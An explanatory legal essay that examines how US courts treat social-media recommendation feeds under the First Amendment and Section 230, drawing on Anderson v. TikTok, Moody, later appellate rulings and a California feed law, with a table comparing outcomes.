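Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after imitating a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended the video on her For You page. A trial court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, but in August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The judges reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* indicated, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech as well as the video maker's, and Section 230 did not cover it.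 They added that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

The Third Circuit thought that *Moody*'s footnote about feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour did not apply, because TikTok's algorithm allegedly also used age, other demographic details and metadata. But Judge Davila treated location and other user data as part of what makes a feed a mirror of the user. So the Third Circuit held that TikTok's For You recommendations were its own speech, at least on the facts alleged, while Davila found that TikTok had failed to show that they were.

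TikTok's two positions can be reconciled fairly easily. A bookshop expresses something by putting a book in its window, even though it did not write the book. Similarly, a platform could own the arrangement of a feed while each video's content belonged to its creator. Section 230 would then protect the platform when a lawsuit was really about a video's content. Cases like Anderson's are harder because the complaint is that the company pushed the video to a child who had not asked for it. The alleged harm then includes the message "We think you will find this interesting", which no user wrote.

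Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a divided New York appeals court rejected claims arising from a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority acknowledged that its reasoning was a case of "heads I win, tails you lose", since Section 230 protects the platforms if recommendations are other people's content, and the First Amendment protects them if recommendations are their own speech.

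The state's side has the reverse problem, because its argument against expression could help platforms claim immunity. Davila agreed with California that the feeds resemble "dumb pipes" that merely emit what they are fed. That is close to the kind of host Section 230 was written to protect, so a company that loses the argument about expression could quote the phrase in a damages case. The phrase also fits poorly with EPIC's claim that the feed amplifies some posts over others. Austin and Levy say that denying First Amendment protection to learned algorithms would not affect Section 230. The statute does have its own wording, but a court that followed *Anderson* would lose its reason for denying immunity if it found that the recommendation was not the platform's speech.

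Plaintiffs can also avoid the immunity by challenging a product's design, as KGM did in Los Angeles. The law professor Nita Farahany traces this approach to *Lemmon*, an earlier case that distinguished design from publishing. She points out that *Moody* complicates this approach by suggesting that algorithmic curation is speech. If behavioural ranking counts as design and not as speech, as EPIC's account would suggest, companies could lose both the immunity and the free-speech defence.

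| How a court sees the recommendation | First Amendment challenge by the operator to a law on feeds | Section 230 defence in a lawsuit over a recommended post |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own speech | Possible | Fails under *Anderson*, though the operator can still invoke the First Amendment |
| The operator's arrangement of other people's speech | Possible | May succeed if the claim is about what the post said |
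| A passive channel for other people's speech | Weak | Probably succeeds |
| A feature of the product's design | Weak | May fail |

Users could still bring their own First Amendment challenge to a law on feeds in all four cases.

The US Supreme Court has not decided which of these descriptions is right. In June, Calvert (2026) wrote in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that lower courts were still working out how *Moody*, platforms' use of algorithms and Section 230 immunity fit together, and asked whether a Supreme Court battle was coming. Davila's order is before the Ninth Circuit, but the motions he denied concerned the First Amendment and the law's vagueness, not Section 230. The November suits against AB 1709 raise both the First Amendment and Section 230.
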